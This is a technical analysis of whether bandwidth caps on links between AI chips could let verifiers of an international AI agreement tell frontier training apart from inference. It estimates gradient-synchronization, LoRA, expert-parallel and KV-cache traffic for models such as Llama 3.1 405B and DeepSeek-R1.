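# Whether any interconnect threshold separates frontier AI training from legitimate workloads

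## What an interconnect threshold limits and what clean separation means

An interconnect threshold is a limit on how fast AI chips can exchange data over the links between them. These links, called interconnect, can run within a server, a rack or a data center, or between sites. Researchers who study how countries could verify an agreement to restrict AI development have suggested such limits for several years. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names a networking limit on data centers as something an agreement might set and inspectors would then have to check.

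Limiting the links between chips has drawn interest because developers use the same chips to train a model, which means building it from data, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, sells its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, for both jobs. An inspector who has counted the chips in a building therefore knows how much training the operator could do, but little about whether any is going on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, made the fullest early case for limiting the links instead. They argued that a low enough limit would block large training runs but still allow text inference, and that the inspector would never need to see the operator's code, data or models. The idea's appeal depends on that selectivity, because a limit that slowed both uses would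 amount to confiscating the chips.

### Where a limit can sit

Data on its way out of a chip can pass through four kinds of link, and a limit could sit at any of them.

Chip links join the chips inside one server or rack. Each chip in the Vera Rubin rack has 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) of this bandwidth, both directions combined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The 2022 US export rules set a limit on chip-link bandwidth. The responsible agency dropped it a year later because, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, chip makers could game it too easily.

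A pod is a group of chips with fast links among themselves, considered as one unit behind a boundary. The data rate per direction between the pod and everything outside it is the boundary bandwidth. If one Vera Rubin rack counts as a pod, its boundary bandwidth is 72 times the 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) of networking that each chip has. (NVIDIA's own "POD" is a larger thing, a set of forty racks.)

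The cluster network is the switches and cables that join the racks of a data center. A limit on this network would apply to all the connected machines as a group. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, an adjustable cap on the number of chips that may connect or on the total bandwidth among them. A regulator could raise or lower the cap for each operator. The paper contrasts this with a fixed pod, whose membership the manufacturer sets in advance.

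The site connection links the data center to the outside world. Chip makers' datasheets do not cover it, so the table uses a figure from Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, as a rough stand-in for an AI campus. A 100 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) switch there served the batch-computing cluster described in *Accelerating Machine Learning Inference with GPUs in ProtoDUNE Data Processing* (2023). Limits at this level are usually meant to stop thieves from copying a model out of the building. Scher and Thiergart point out that preventing theft and discouraging joint training between pods call for different limits, because a ten-hour transfer might be slow enough to discourage joint training, but a thief would be willing to wait that long.

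| Where the limit sits | What crosses it | Example speed in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chip links | Traffic between chips in one rack | 1.8 TB/s per chip |
| Pod boundary | Everything entering or leaving a 72-chip rack | 115 Tb/s (14.4 TB/s) per rack |
| Cluster network | Traffic between racks in a data center | 1.6 Tb/s (0.2 TB/s) per chip |
| Site connection | Traffic between the data center and outside | 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) for the laboratory's cluster |

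Interconnect speeds are easy to misread because engineers usually quote network speeds in bits (b) and chip links in bytes (B), and a byte is eight bits. NVIDIA gives the network connection of its GB300 rack, the generation before Vera Rubin, as 800 Gb/s per chip, but its *Appendix B*, a hardware list for the same generation, lists "800 GB/s" for the network card, which is eight times too high. Confusing one-way and two-way speeds can add a factor of two, and mistaking a per-chip figure for a per-rack one adds a factor of 72. Together, the three mistakes could make a figure wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

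### What crosses the wire

A model consists of parameters, billions of numbers that determine its output. In a training step, chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error, and work backward to compute a gradient, which shows how to correct each parameter. Inference only runs the model forward, turning input tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) into output tokens.

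To train a very large model in a reasonable time, developers run many copies of it at once on different data, which is called data parallelism. After each step, the copies have to average their gradients, or they would become different models. This gradient synchronization is normally done with an all-reduce, a collective operation that gives every participant the same combined result. Because there is one gradient for every parameter, each copy sends and receives a block of data about as large as the model at every step, however little text it processed.

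A single copy of a large model is also too big for one chip, so developers split it across several. They can do this in three ways, together called model parallelism.

- Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer of the model. The chips must merge their partial results in every layer before the next can begin, which makes for so much traffic that developers try to keep it on the chip links.
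- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different chips. For each token, a list of intermediate values called activations crosses from one chip to the next. In Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model of 405 billion parameters on which Scher and Thiergart base their estimates, that list takes about 33 kilobytes, while the token itself fits in 17 bits. In training, a gradient of the same size comes back the other way.
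- Expert parallelism suits models that send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, or experts. With the experts on different chips, every chip sends different activations to every other and waits for the results, an exchange known as all-to-all.

Inference on a large model needs model parallelism just as training does, so a cap on the links between individual chips would hurt both. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) observe in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that both jobs involve heavy traffic among the dozens or low hundreds of chips that hold one copy of a model, but only training requires an exchange between copies. A copy that serves users takes in requests and returns answers without needing anything from other copies. Most proposals for a cap therefore put it at the pod boundary.

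### A threshold has three quantities

A threshold at that boundary needs a speed, a pod size and a period over which the verifier averages the traffic. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the company's design brief for an untested system, specifies 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction for a pod of 72 chips, averaged over 60 seconds. That limit would leave a Vera Rubin rack with about one part in 115,000 of its normal outside bandwidth.

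A pod has to be large enough to serve big models but too small to train them. Llama 3.1 405B at its usual 16-bit precision does not fit on a server of eight H100s (an earlier NVIDIA chip), and Scher and Thiergart expect efficient inference to need something like 128 chips. But a cap at the pod's boundary does not limit traffic inside it, so a large enough pod could be used as a training cluster. Lucid Computing proposes limiting memory too. Training a model takes roughly six to ten times as much memory as running it, so a pod with just enough memory to serve the largest permitted model could not hold a training copy of a bigger one. The operator would have to spread that copy over several pods, and the cap would then limit the model-parallel traffic as well. Lucid Computing concedes that this would not prevent the training of models small enough to train inside one pod.

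The averaging period matters because legitimate traffic comes in bursts. A pod has to load a model before serving it, and loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days at Scher and Thiergart's illustrative cap of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) each way. They would therefore let the operator switch to full speed periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. A long averaging period also allows large bursts, but with less control over them. A cap of 1 Gb/s allows a burst of 7.5 GB if averaged over a minute and 10.8 TB if averaged over a day, which is enough to move Llama 3.1 405B thirteen times.

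Training traffic is also bursty. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, but a gradient exchange in their tests finished in milliseconds, and they warn that a violator could time exchanges to fall between readings. They addressed this with a second alarm on total volume, set at 2 GB an hour.

### Clean separation

A threshold achieves clean separation if it makes prohibited training impractically slow and leaves permitted work close to its normal speed. Its two error rates are the share of permitted work it slows too much and the share of prohibited training it fails to slow enough. Lowering the threshold raises the first and reduces the second.

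Slowing or falsely flagging permitted work is more than a nuisance. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues about verification technology in general that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that, to be impractically slow, training should take 100 times as long as it would on the same chips with fast links, which turns a three-month run into one of 25 years. Lucid Computing measures the slowdown as a ratio of chip-hours with and without the limit. Counting chip-hours makes it clearer that a violator with enough chips can make up for the slowdown by using more of them instead of taking more time.

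With a slowdown target in hand, the condition for clean separation is easy to write down. Let *T* be the boundary bandwidth a pod needs to take part in prohibited training at full speed, *P* the most that any permitted work needs, *B* the cap and *S* the target. When the boundary is the bottleneck, training under the cap takes about *T*/*B* times as long as normal. Permitted work escapes if *B* is at least *P*, and training slows enough if *T*/*B* is at least *S*. A suitable cap therefore has to satisfy

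*P* ≤ *B* ≤ *T*/*S*

and one exists only if *T*/*P* is at least *S*. With a target of 100, it is no use showing that training needs ten times the bandwidth of permitted work.

*T* depends heavily on whether the operator is trying to get around the limit. For workloads as developers run them today, Scher and Thiergart calculate a *T*/*P* of about 1.5 million for Llama 3.1 405B, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured a difference of about 100,000 between training and inference on two small servers. An operator who knows about the cap will train differently. Low-communication training is designed for slow links. The copies work separately for many steps and synchronize rarely, often with compressed updates. Scher and Thiergart allow for it by assuming updates 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which lowers *T*/*P* to about 150. On their numbers, a cap that slows training a hundredfold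 must then lie between 85 and 131 kilobytes per second in each direction for a pod of 128 chips, and they chose 125. Permitted users could also compress their text far below 17 bits a token, which would widen that window. An agreement between rival states has to work with the ratio of about 150, although 1.5 million is enough for sorting the traffic of a company with nothing to hide.

Some thresholds trigger legal duties without capping bandwidth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, applies special rules to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if, among other tests, the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gb/s (3.1 GB/s; the definition doesn't specify the direction). A harmless cluster covered by these rules takes on legal duties but keeps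 its speed, so the rules can cover a good deal of permitted work, and missing a cluster that should be covered is the more serious error. Clean separation in the strict sense is therefore necessary only for thresholds that cap bandwidth.

### The argument in three premises

The case for a cap comes down to three claims:

1. Frontier training, meaning the training of the largest and most capable new models, needs high boundary bandwidth.
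2. Permitted work does not.
3. The gap between them will last.

The claim about training is strongest for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text and every parameter changes. O'Gara and colleagues limit the claim to current techniques, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin name two methods to which it may not apply. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and learns from their scores, consists largely of inference. LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, so there is less to synchronize.

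The second premise is false if it covers all permitted work. The Fermilab jobs used a neural network to analyze data from a particle detector, which is a harmless form of inference. Each job processed 4.1 gigabits of data about every 25 seconds, an average of 164 Mb/s in total traffic, and about 600 of them would have filled the 100 Gb/s switch. A single job would far exceed the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart would allow a whole pod. Image and video generation may also need more bandwidth than text, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test uses outside AI such as weather simulation. Defenders of a cap can reply that the parties to an agreement choose what to permit under the cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and putting those that handle larger data under extra supervision. The premise then holds, but only for a narrower range of work, and the burden falls on people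 with other workloads.

Opinions differ most on whether the gap will last. Scher and Thiergart think better low-communication methods are unlikely to close it, though they expect the limits to need revision over time. O'Gara and colleagues are more worried and think decentralized training could become a larger challenge. The cap could also fail even if the gap lasts. Scher and Thiergart consider it possible that developers will come to spend most of their training budget on generating synthetic data. Most of the work of training would then be inference, which the cap would not slow.

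## How much data gradient synchronization moves

The first premise, that frontier training needs high boundary bandwidth, can be checked mostly by arithmetic. The simplest case is a cluster in which every pod holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of each batch of text. In each training step, every pod runs a forward pass, then a backward pass that computes the gradients from the last layer to the first. An all-reduce then averages the gradients across the pods, and every pod uses the average to update its parameters.

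Apart from the text itself, only the all-reduce brings in data from outside the pod. If each pod sends out its full gradients and gets the average back at every step, the lowest average rate that avoids a delay is, in each direction,

*T* = parameters × bytes per gradient ÷ step time

This rate is the *T* in the condition for clean separation. Pods can start the exchange before the backward pass ends, because the last layers' gradients are ready first. When the exchange and the computation don't overlap, the link has to run faster than *T* for part of the step and is idle for the rest.

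The formula applies when a central server adds up the gradients, which requires the server to have enough bandwidth for all the pods at once. Large clusters usually divide this work among the pods instead. Each pod collects all the pods' gradients for one slice of the model, adds them up and sends the result to the others. This removes the bottleneck at the server, but each pod then sends and receives about twice as much data as the formula gives.

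### The Llama 3.1 405B example

Scher and Thiergart applied the formula to Llama 3.1 405B. With 405 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, a pod of 128 H100s sends about 812 GB and receives the same amount in each training step. Over a 6.2-second step, that is 131 GB/s (about 1 Tb/s) in each direction.

Most of the inputs come from Meta's own account of the training, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For much of the run, Meta used 16,384 chips. It split each copy of the model eight ways by tensor and sixteen ways by pipeline, so each copy used 128 chips and there were 128 copies. Each copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, for a total batch of about 16.8 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 4.1 × 10¹⁹ for the batch. Meta's chips averaged 400 trillion operations per second each, so a step takes 6.2 seconds.

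Meta exchanged gradients in a 32-bit format, which takes four bytes per gradient rather than the assumed two. It also used sharded training, in which the copies divide the data of the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) among themselves and must then exchange the updated weights. If both exchanges happened once per step, each pod sent and received 1.6 TB of gradients and 0.8 TB of weights, or about 390 GB/s in each direction. Scher and Thiergart's figure is therefore about a third of what this run probably needed. They deliberately estimated low to test whether the gap would remain under pessimistic assumptions.

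For inference they used the speeds in Meta's paper, where 16 chips read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB/s at 17 bits per token. Generating text is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, so only about 17 KB/s would leave the pod. Dividing 131 GB/s by the larger figure, 85 KB/s, gives the ratio of about 1.5 million.

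The inference estimate in that ratio is less reliable than the training estimate. Larger groups of chips may serve many more tokens per chip than 16 can, which Scher and Thiergart call a major source of error. Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a newer estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 1.34 TB of gradients. With an assumed step of 10 seconds, a pod would need 134 GB/s in each direction, almost the same as for Llama. But they put inference at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip, some thirty times the Llama figure. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 chips would then need 1.4 MB/s for its tokens, which lowers the ratio to about 100,000.

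### Why the traffic between pods matters

A rate of 131 GB/s is about 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) per chip in each direction. Each of Meta's chips had a network link of 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) each way, so even the higher estimate of 390 GB/s per pod would have used only about 6% of that capacity. Meta built the top layer of its network, which joins groups of 3,072 chips, with a seventh of full capacity. That still leaves about 7 GB/s per chip when all of them send at once.

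Model parallelism demands much more of the network than gradient synchronization does. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta kept tensor parallelism inside single servers but let data parallelism cross the whole network because gradient exchange tolerates delay better. For expert parallelism, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its latest models, gives the rule of thumb that 1 GB/s of bandwidth is enough to keep up with 6.1 trillion operations per second on the larger model. A chip running at 400 trillion operations per second would therefore need about 65 GB/s in each direction, which is about 65 times each chip's share of Llama's gradient traffic.

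Inference also uses model parallelism, so heavy traffic between chips is not a sign of training. Training can be recognized by its traffic between pods, which is equally heavy in both directions and recurs every few seconds for weeks, in every pod at once. Loading a model for inference moves as much data as one synchronization, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that the data goes only one way.

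An operator could avoid exchanging gradients between pods by splitting a single copy of the model across them, but the pods would then have to exchange other data. One way to do this is to keep each expert in only one pod. *Tevatron Meets Megatron* (2026), a paper on training search-ranking models, explains that spreading experts over more chips leaves fewer duplicates of each expert to synchronize, but requires sending tokens to the chips that hold the experts they need. By DeepSeek's rule, a pod of 128 chips that sent nearly all its tokens to experts elsewhere would need around 8 TB/s in each direction, about sixty times as much as Llama's gradient exchange.

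Another way is to give each pod some of the layers, so that activations pass between pods. Scher and Thiergart considered a model designed for this, split across 128 pods and with only 5,000 activation values per token. Under their 1 Mb/s cap, it would process 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million per second in Meta's run.

### What raises and lowers the rate

Step time depends on how much text each pod has to process. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, the time per step is six operations per parameter per token divided by the pod's speed. Putting this into the first formula gives

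*T* = bytes per gradient × pod speed ÷ (6 × tokens per pod per step)

The data rate does not depend on the number of parameters, because a model twice as large has twice as many gradients to send but also takes twice as long per step. Faster chips raise the rate because they finish each step sooner.

The number of tokens per pod per step is the easiest quantity for an operator to change. When Meta trained on 8,192 chips instead of 16,384, it kept the total batch the same, so each copy of the model processed twice as many tokens between exchanges. The step took about 11.6 seconds, and the minimum rate was 70 GB/s per pod in each direction. Adding pods without enlarging the batch gives each pod fewer tokens per step, which shortens the step and raises the minimum rate.

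Meta also changed the batch size during training, starting at 4 million tokens for stability and later raising it to 8 million and then 16 million for efficiency. With 4 million tokens spread over 16,384 chips at the same speed, each pod would have needed about 520 GB/s in each direction. Beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, adding more text to a batch barely improves each update and wastes computation. This limit varies with the optimizer. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, credit a newer optimizer called Muon with raising it, and they trained their largest model on batches of 134 million tokens, eight times Meta's largest.

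Four-byte gradients need twice the bandwidth of two-byte ones. Scher and Thiergart assume two bytes, which is fewer than Meta used in 2024 but has since become realistic. *DeepSeek-V4* describes rounding the experts' gradients to 16 bits before sending them, which halved the traffic. To keep rounding errors from accumulating, each chip collects the 16-bit values and adds them at 32-bit precision.

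Sharded training adds to the traffic only if the shards are in different pods. In its fullest form, chips fetch the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. Meta kept the weights in memory after the forward pass to avoid the second fetch. Sirovatka and colleagues sharded their model within groups of 128 chips and kept a full replica in each group. If each group were a pod, only the averaging of gradients between replicas would have to cross the pod boundary. An operator trying to stay under a cap would presumably choose the same arrangement.

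Mixture-of-experts models need a higher synchronization rate. Each token uses only a few experts, but the tokens in a batch together use nearly all of them, so nearly every parameter has a gradient. Compared with a dense model of the same total size, each step takes less time but produces about as much gradient data. The rate given by the dense-model formula therefore has to be multiplied by the ratio of total parameters to those active for each token. That ratio is about 31 for Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues' largest model, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token.

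### More recent training runs

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model from 2024, but most large models whose developers have published details since then are mixtures of experts. Kimi K2, from China's Moonshot AI, has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on faster optimizers, estimates that a training step for Kimi K2 would take 15.9 seconds on 2,048 chips, with 256 chips per copy of the model and a batch of 67 million tokens. The gradients come to 2.2 TB at two bytes each, so each group of 256 chips would need 138 GB/s in each direction.

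Trinity Large is a closer comparison with Llama because it has nearly as many parameters and also used groups of 128 chips. Its developers trained it on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips. If each had run at the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta got from its older chips, a step would have taken about 13 seconds and each group would have needed 63 GB/s in each direction. The B300 is faster, so each group may have needed more than that.

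| Training run | Chips per copy | Gradients per step, each direction | Step time | Average rate per copy, each direction | Gradient data per token processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8,192 chips | 128 | 0.81 TB | 11.6 s | 70 GB/s | 3.1 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 chips | 128 | 0.81 TB | 6.2 s | 131 GB/s | 6.2 MB |
| Kimi K2, estimated | 256 | 2.2 TB | 15.9 s | 138 GB/s | 0.26 MB |
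| Trinity Large, at Llama's chip speed | 128 | 0.80 TB | 12.8 s | 63 GB/s | 0.10 MB |

*All rows assume two bytes per gradient and one full exchange per step.*

The absolute rate has hardly changed, and DeepSeek's largest V4 model is also consistent with this. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and so 3.2 TB of gradients. If a step took 20 seconds, for example, each copy of the model would need 160 GB/s in each direction.

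The last column of the table shows that gradient traffic per token fell from 6.2 MB for Llama's pods to about 0.1 MB for Trinity Large's groups, mainly because each group processed 64 times as many tokens per step. A token is about two bytes, so gradient traffic has fallen from roughly three million times the text passing through a pod to tens of thousands of times. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's ratio of 100,000 therefore describes current practice better than 1.5 million does. That is still far above the hundredfold gap that a cap needs when the operator trains in the usual way. But if low-communication training saved the full factor of 10,000 that Scher and Thiergart allow for, the ratio would fall to about ten. The combined saving may be smaller, since large batches already make synchronization less frequent.

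Recent runs also use fewer copies of the model, which limits how much a cap can slow them. An operator can give up on synchronization and train in a single pod, provided the training data for one copy fits in the pod's memory. Meta spent 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on Llama 3.1 405B, about 67 days' work for 16,384 chips at full pace. One pod of 128 chips would have needed over 23 years, which just meets the target of a hundredfold slowdown. Trinity Large had only 16 groups of 128 chips. A single group could have done the whole job in 16 times the time with no outside traffic, so no cap at that boundary, however low, could have slowed the run a hundredfold. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a still smaller run, in which 512 chips trained eight copies of a mixture-of-experts model in about 70 days. One copy's 64 chips would have taken about a year and a half, if the optimizer's data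 had fitted in their memory. For runs of this size, a verifier would need smaller pods or a limit on memory like the one Lucid Computing proposes.

### Training a small added set of weights

Everything so far assumes that training changes all the parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. The developer adds two thin matrices alongside each large weight matrix, and their product has the same shape as the large matrix. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. Only the thin matrices have gradients to synchronize, although the forward and backward passes still run through the whole model.

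With the dimensions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives for the 405B model, rank-16 additions beside every attention and feed-forward matrix would have about 620 million trainable parameters, or 0.15% of the total. Their gradients would take up 1.25 GB at two bytes each. At the same 6.2 seconds per step, a pod would need about 200 MB/s (1.6 Gb/s) in each direction, 650 times less than for full training. The real figure might be somewhat higher, because the chips skip the gradients of the frozen weights and so finish each step sooner.

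Under Lucid Computing's proposed limit of 1 Gb/s in each direction, exchanging these gradients would take about 10 seconds, so training would run at more than half its normal speed. Meta fine-tuned its largest models, adapting them after pre-training, in about 9,000 steps. Exchanging gradients that many times at 1 Gb/s would take about 25 hours with LoRA and almost two years with full gradients. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s would be a real obstacle, since the LoRA exchanges alone would take nearly three years. But an operator who also synchronized less often could cut that time sharply. With the full 10,000-fold saving, LoRA would need only 20 KB/s in each direction, less than the 85 KB/s that inference needs, but an update this compact may not shrink that much further.

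Fine-tuning generally uses far less text than pre-training, so one pod may be enough and the operator may not need to cross the boundary. A memory limit would not help much either. Full training needs much more memory than inference, largely because the chips have to store gradients and optimizer data for every parameter. LoRA needs these only for the small number of parameters it adds, so a pod sized to serve a model may also have room to fine-tune it if the batches are small.

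A limit designed to stop full training thus leaves an operator fairly free to adapt an existing model. An agreement that bans only the pre-training of new models could tolerate that. The greater danger for a cap would be a way to pre-train a model from scratch with LoRA, perhaps by training one small addition after another and merging each into the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the open research questions.

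## How much communication inference needs inside and between pods

The second premise is that permitted work needs little bandwidth across the pod boundary. This has to hold first for serving language models, the main use that a cap is meant to spare. The chips that share one copy of a model exchange a lot of data, and how much of it leaves the pod depends on the pod's size and how the operator divides the work.

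Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate values for each token in the KV cache. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step instead of processing the prompt again. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while decode depends more on how fast the chips can read their own memory.

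### Traffic inside a pod

Under tensor parallelism, the chips merge their partial results with two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it needs 252 all-reduces per token. Each all-reduce combines 33 KB of activations, or about 8 MB per token in total.

During decode, delay matters even more than volume. No layer can start until the all-reduce before it has finished, and the next token can't start until the current one is complete. To give a user 20 tokens per second, all 252 exchanges and the arithmetic between them have to fit into 50 milliseconds, so each exchange can take at most 0.2 milliseconds. A link with ample bandwidth but high latency would still slow decode. Prefill is less sensitive to latency because thousands of tokens pass through each layer together, which spreads the delay of each exchange across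 all of them.

Adding chips therefore stops helping fairly soon. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) describes tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a supercomputer with four chips per server. Response time fell when the number of chips rose from four to eight, but stayed flat or grew beyond 16.

Mixture-of-experts models replace most of the feed-forward all-reduces with two all-to-all exchanges, one out to the experts and one back. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as DeepSeek-R1, has 58 expert layers and sends 7,168 values per token to eight experts in each (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). At the precisions DeepSeek uses in training, one byte per value on the way out and two on the way back, each token generates about 10 MB of traffic.

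Multiplying this by a real serving speed gives a data rate. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the serving software SGLang generated 22,300 tokens per second on each server of eight H100s. If every expert a token needs is on another chip, each chip sends and receives about 28 GB/s, roughly 28 times a chip's share of Llama's gradient exchange.

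Operators accept this traffic because spreading the experts across chips leaves each chip more memory for KV caches, so it can serve more users at once. It also means that each time a chip reads an expert's weights from memory, it can apply them to tokens from more users. Those reads are the slow part of decode.

In DeepSeek's published 2024 layout, a prefill unit has 32 chips and a decode unit has 320, with one expert on each chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later layout that keeps 32 chips for prefill but reduces decode to 144, with two of the regular experts on each chip plus one that every token uses. DeepSeek runs both stages on H800s, in eight-chip servers joined by 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) links. To hide the communication delay, the chips alternate between two batches, computing attention for one while the other waits for its experts.

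Neither decode unit fits in a pod of 72 or 128 chips. If a 144-chip unit were split across two pods of 72, about half of the expert traffic, around 1 TB/s in each direction, would cross between the pods. That is several times what gradient synchronization needs, so under any useful cap the operator would have to shrink the unit to fit inside one pod.

### How large a pod has to be

Shrinking a decode unit slows it somewhat, and two sets of measurements suggest by how much. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared NVIDIA chips of the same generation in groups of 72 and groups of eight. At 60 tokens per second for each user, a chip in the larger group produced almost three times as many tokens as one in the smaller group. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly vanished, because the chips can serve only a few users at a time at that speed, and a job that small fits in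 one server.

*FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three mixture-of-experts models with 229 to 397 billion parameters in a single 72-chip rack, varying the size of the group of chips the experts were spread over. Using more than four chips raised decode throughput per chip by 22 to 114%, depending on the model and prompt length. The best group had 16 or 32 chips in every case, and 64 did worse. DeepSeek-R1 is larger than these models and may favor a larger group. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) simulated DeepSeek-R1 on 144 chips and found that decode did better in larger groups, while prefill generally did better in smaller ones.

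Within a rack, communication delay hardly grows with the number of chips sharing the experts. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports that a round trip to the experts took about 17 microseconds with one token per chip, whether the group had eight chips or 64. Over 58 expert layers, that adds about a millisecond per token. With 128 tokens per chip, using 64 chips instead of eight cut the time for an expert layer from 182 to 103 microseconds, because each chip had fewer experts' weights to read.

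The tradeoff is less favorable between servers. *PALS* (2026), a study of power use in model serving, reports that mixture-of-experts models produce fewer tokens per joule as their experts are spread over more servers.

A boundary around 72 chips with fast links thus probably reduces throughput only a little for models of this size. A boundary around eight could reduce it by close to two-thirds at ordinary speeds. But the right size could change with the hardware. Fu and colleagues also tested a design that puts attention and the experts on different chips, so that data makes a round trip between them at every layer. On ordinary GPUs it was at best 17% faster than the usual arrangement. They calculate an ideal gain of 2.48 times if the experts run on separate accelerators with very fast memory, such as the Groq chips that NVIDIA pairs with its Vera Rubin rack. A pod would then have to enclose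 the accelerators as well as the rack.

### Text traffic between pods

When a pod holds a complete copy of the model and handles each request from start to finish, only users' prompts and the model's answers have to cross the pod's boundary. An operator serves more people by adding copies. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) treats a group of eight linked chips as the basic unit of serving and describes larger deployments as mainly replicas of that group, with tensor parallelism kept inside each one.

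DeepSeek's service is an example of how little text inference receives and sends. An unofficial copy of the company's account, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), reports 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens for one day in February 2025, on an average of 227 servers with eight chips each. At two bytes per token, the service took in an average of 14 MB/s and sent out 4 MB/s. A single 1 Gb/s connection, which carries 125 MB/s each way, could have handled the text for all 1,800 chips.

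On average, 72 of those chips together took in about 0.6 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of 1.4 MB/s for a 72-chip rack serving DeepSeek-R1 is therefore a plausible upper figure for newer chips under heavy load. That estimate is still about 17 times the 85 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B.

The difference comes from throughput per chip, which rose from about 310 to 10,000 tokens per second. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, and this accounts for a factor of about eleven. Newer chips, lower precision and larger groups probably explain the remaining factor of three. The pod in the newer estimate is smaller, which offsets part of the increase.

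The need for text bandwidth will keep growing as serving gets more efficient. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports a test in which two GB300 chips running only prefill for DeepSeek-R1 each processed 22,476 prompt tokens per second. A full rack at that rate would take in 3.2 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart's illustrative cap of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction would limit the rack to about 4% of that speed, unless the operator compressed the text. But gradient synchronization for Llama needs 131 GB/s, about 40,000 times as much as the rack's 3.2 MB/s.

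### When the KV cache crosses the boundary

Inference needs more communication between pods if prefill and decode happen in different pods. The KV cache for every prompt then has to travel from the prefill chips to the decode chips, and it is vastly larger than the prompt. Operators have good reasons to separate the two stages. When the same chips do both, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress, and a layout that suits one stage rarely suits the other. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers separate the stages in production.

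Its size follows from the model's dimensions. Each of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers has eight key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece for every token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

126 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes ≈ 516 KB per token

Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s processes 40,000 prompt tokens per second. If it did only prefill, it would have to send out 20.6 GB/s of cache, a figure calculated from published dimensions and speeds rather than measured. Training would then need only about six times as much bandwidth as inference, or about 19 times as much if we use the 390 GB/s that Meta's run probably needed. Both ratios are far below the hundredfold gap that a cap requires.

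DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache. Each of its 61 layers stores 512 compressed numbers per token, plus 64 that record the token's position, so the same calculation gives

61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 70 KB per token

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) uses the same figure for the closely related V3.2. The cache is a seventh the size of Llama's, but the model processes prompts much faster. LMSYS reports 52,300 input tokens per second for each eight-chip server, or 837,000 for 128 chips. A prefill pod would send out about 59 GB/s, nearly three times as much as with Llama. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's assumptions, training DeepSeek-R1 would use 134 GB/s, only 2.3 times as much as the prefill pod. Storing the cache in one byte per number would halve the pod's traffic and double that ratio.

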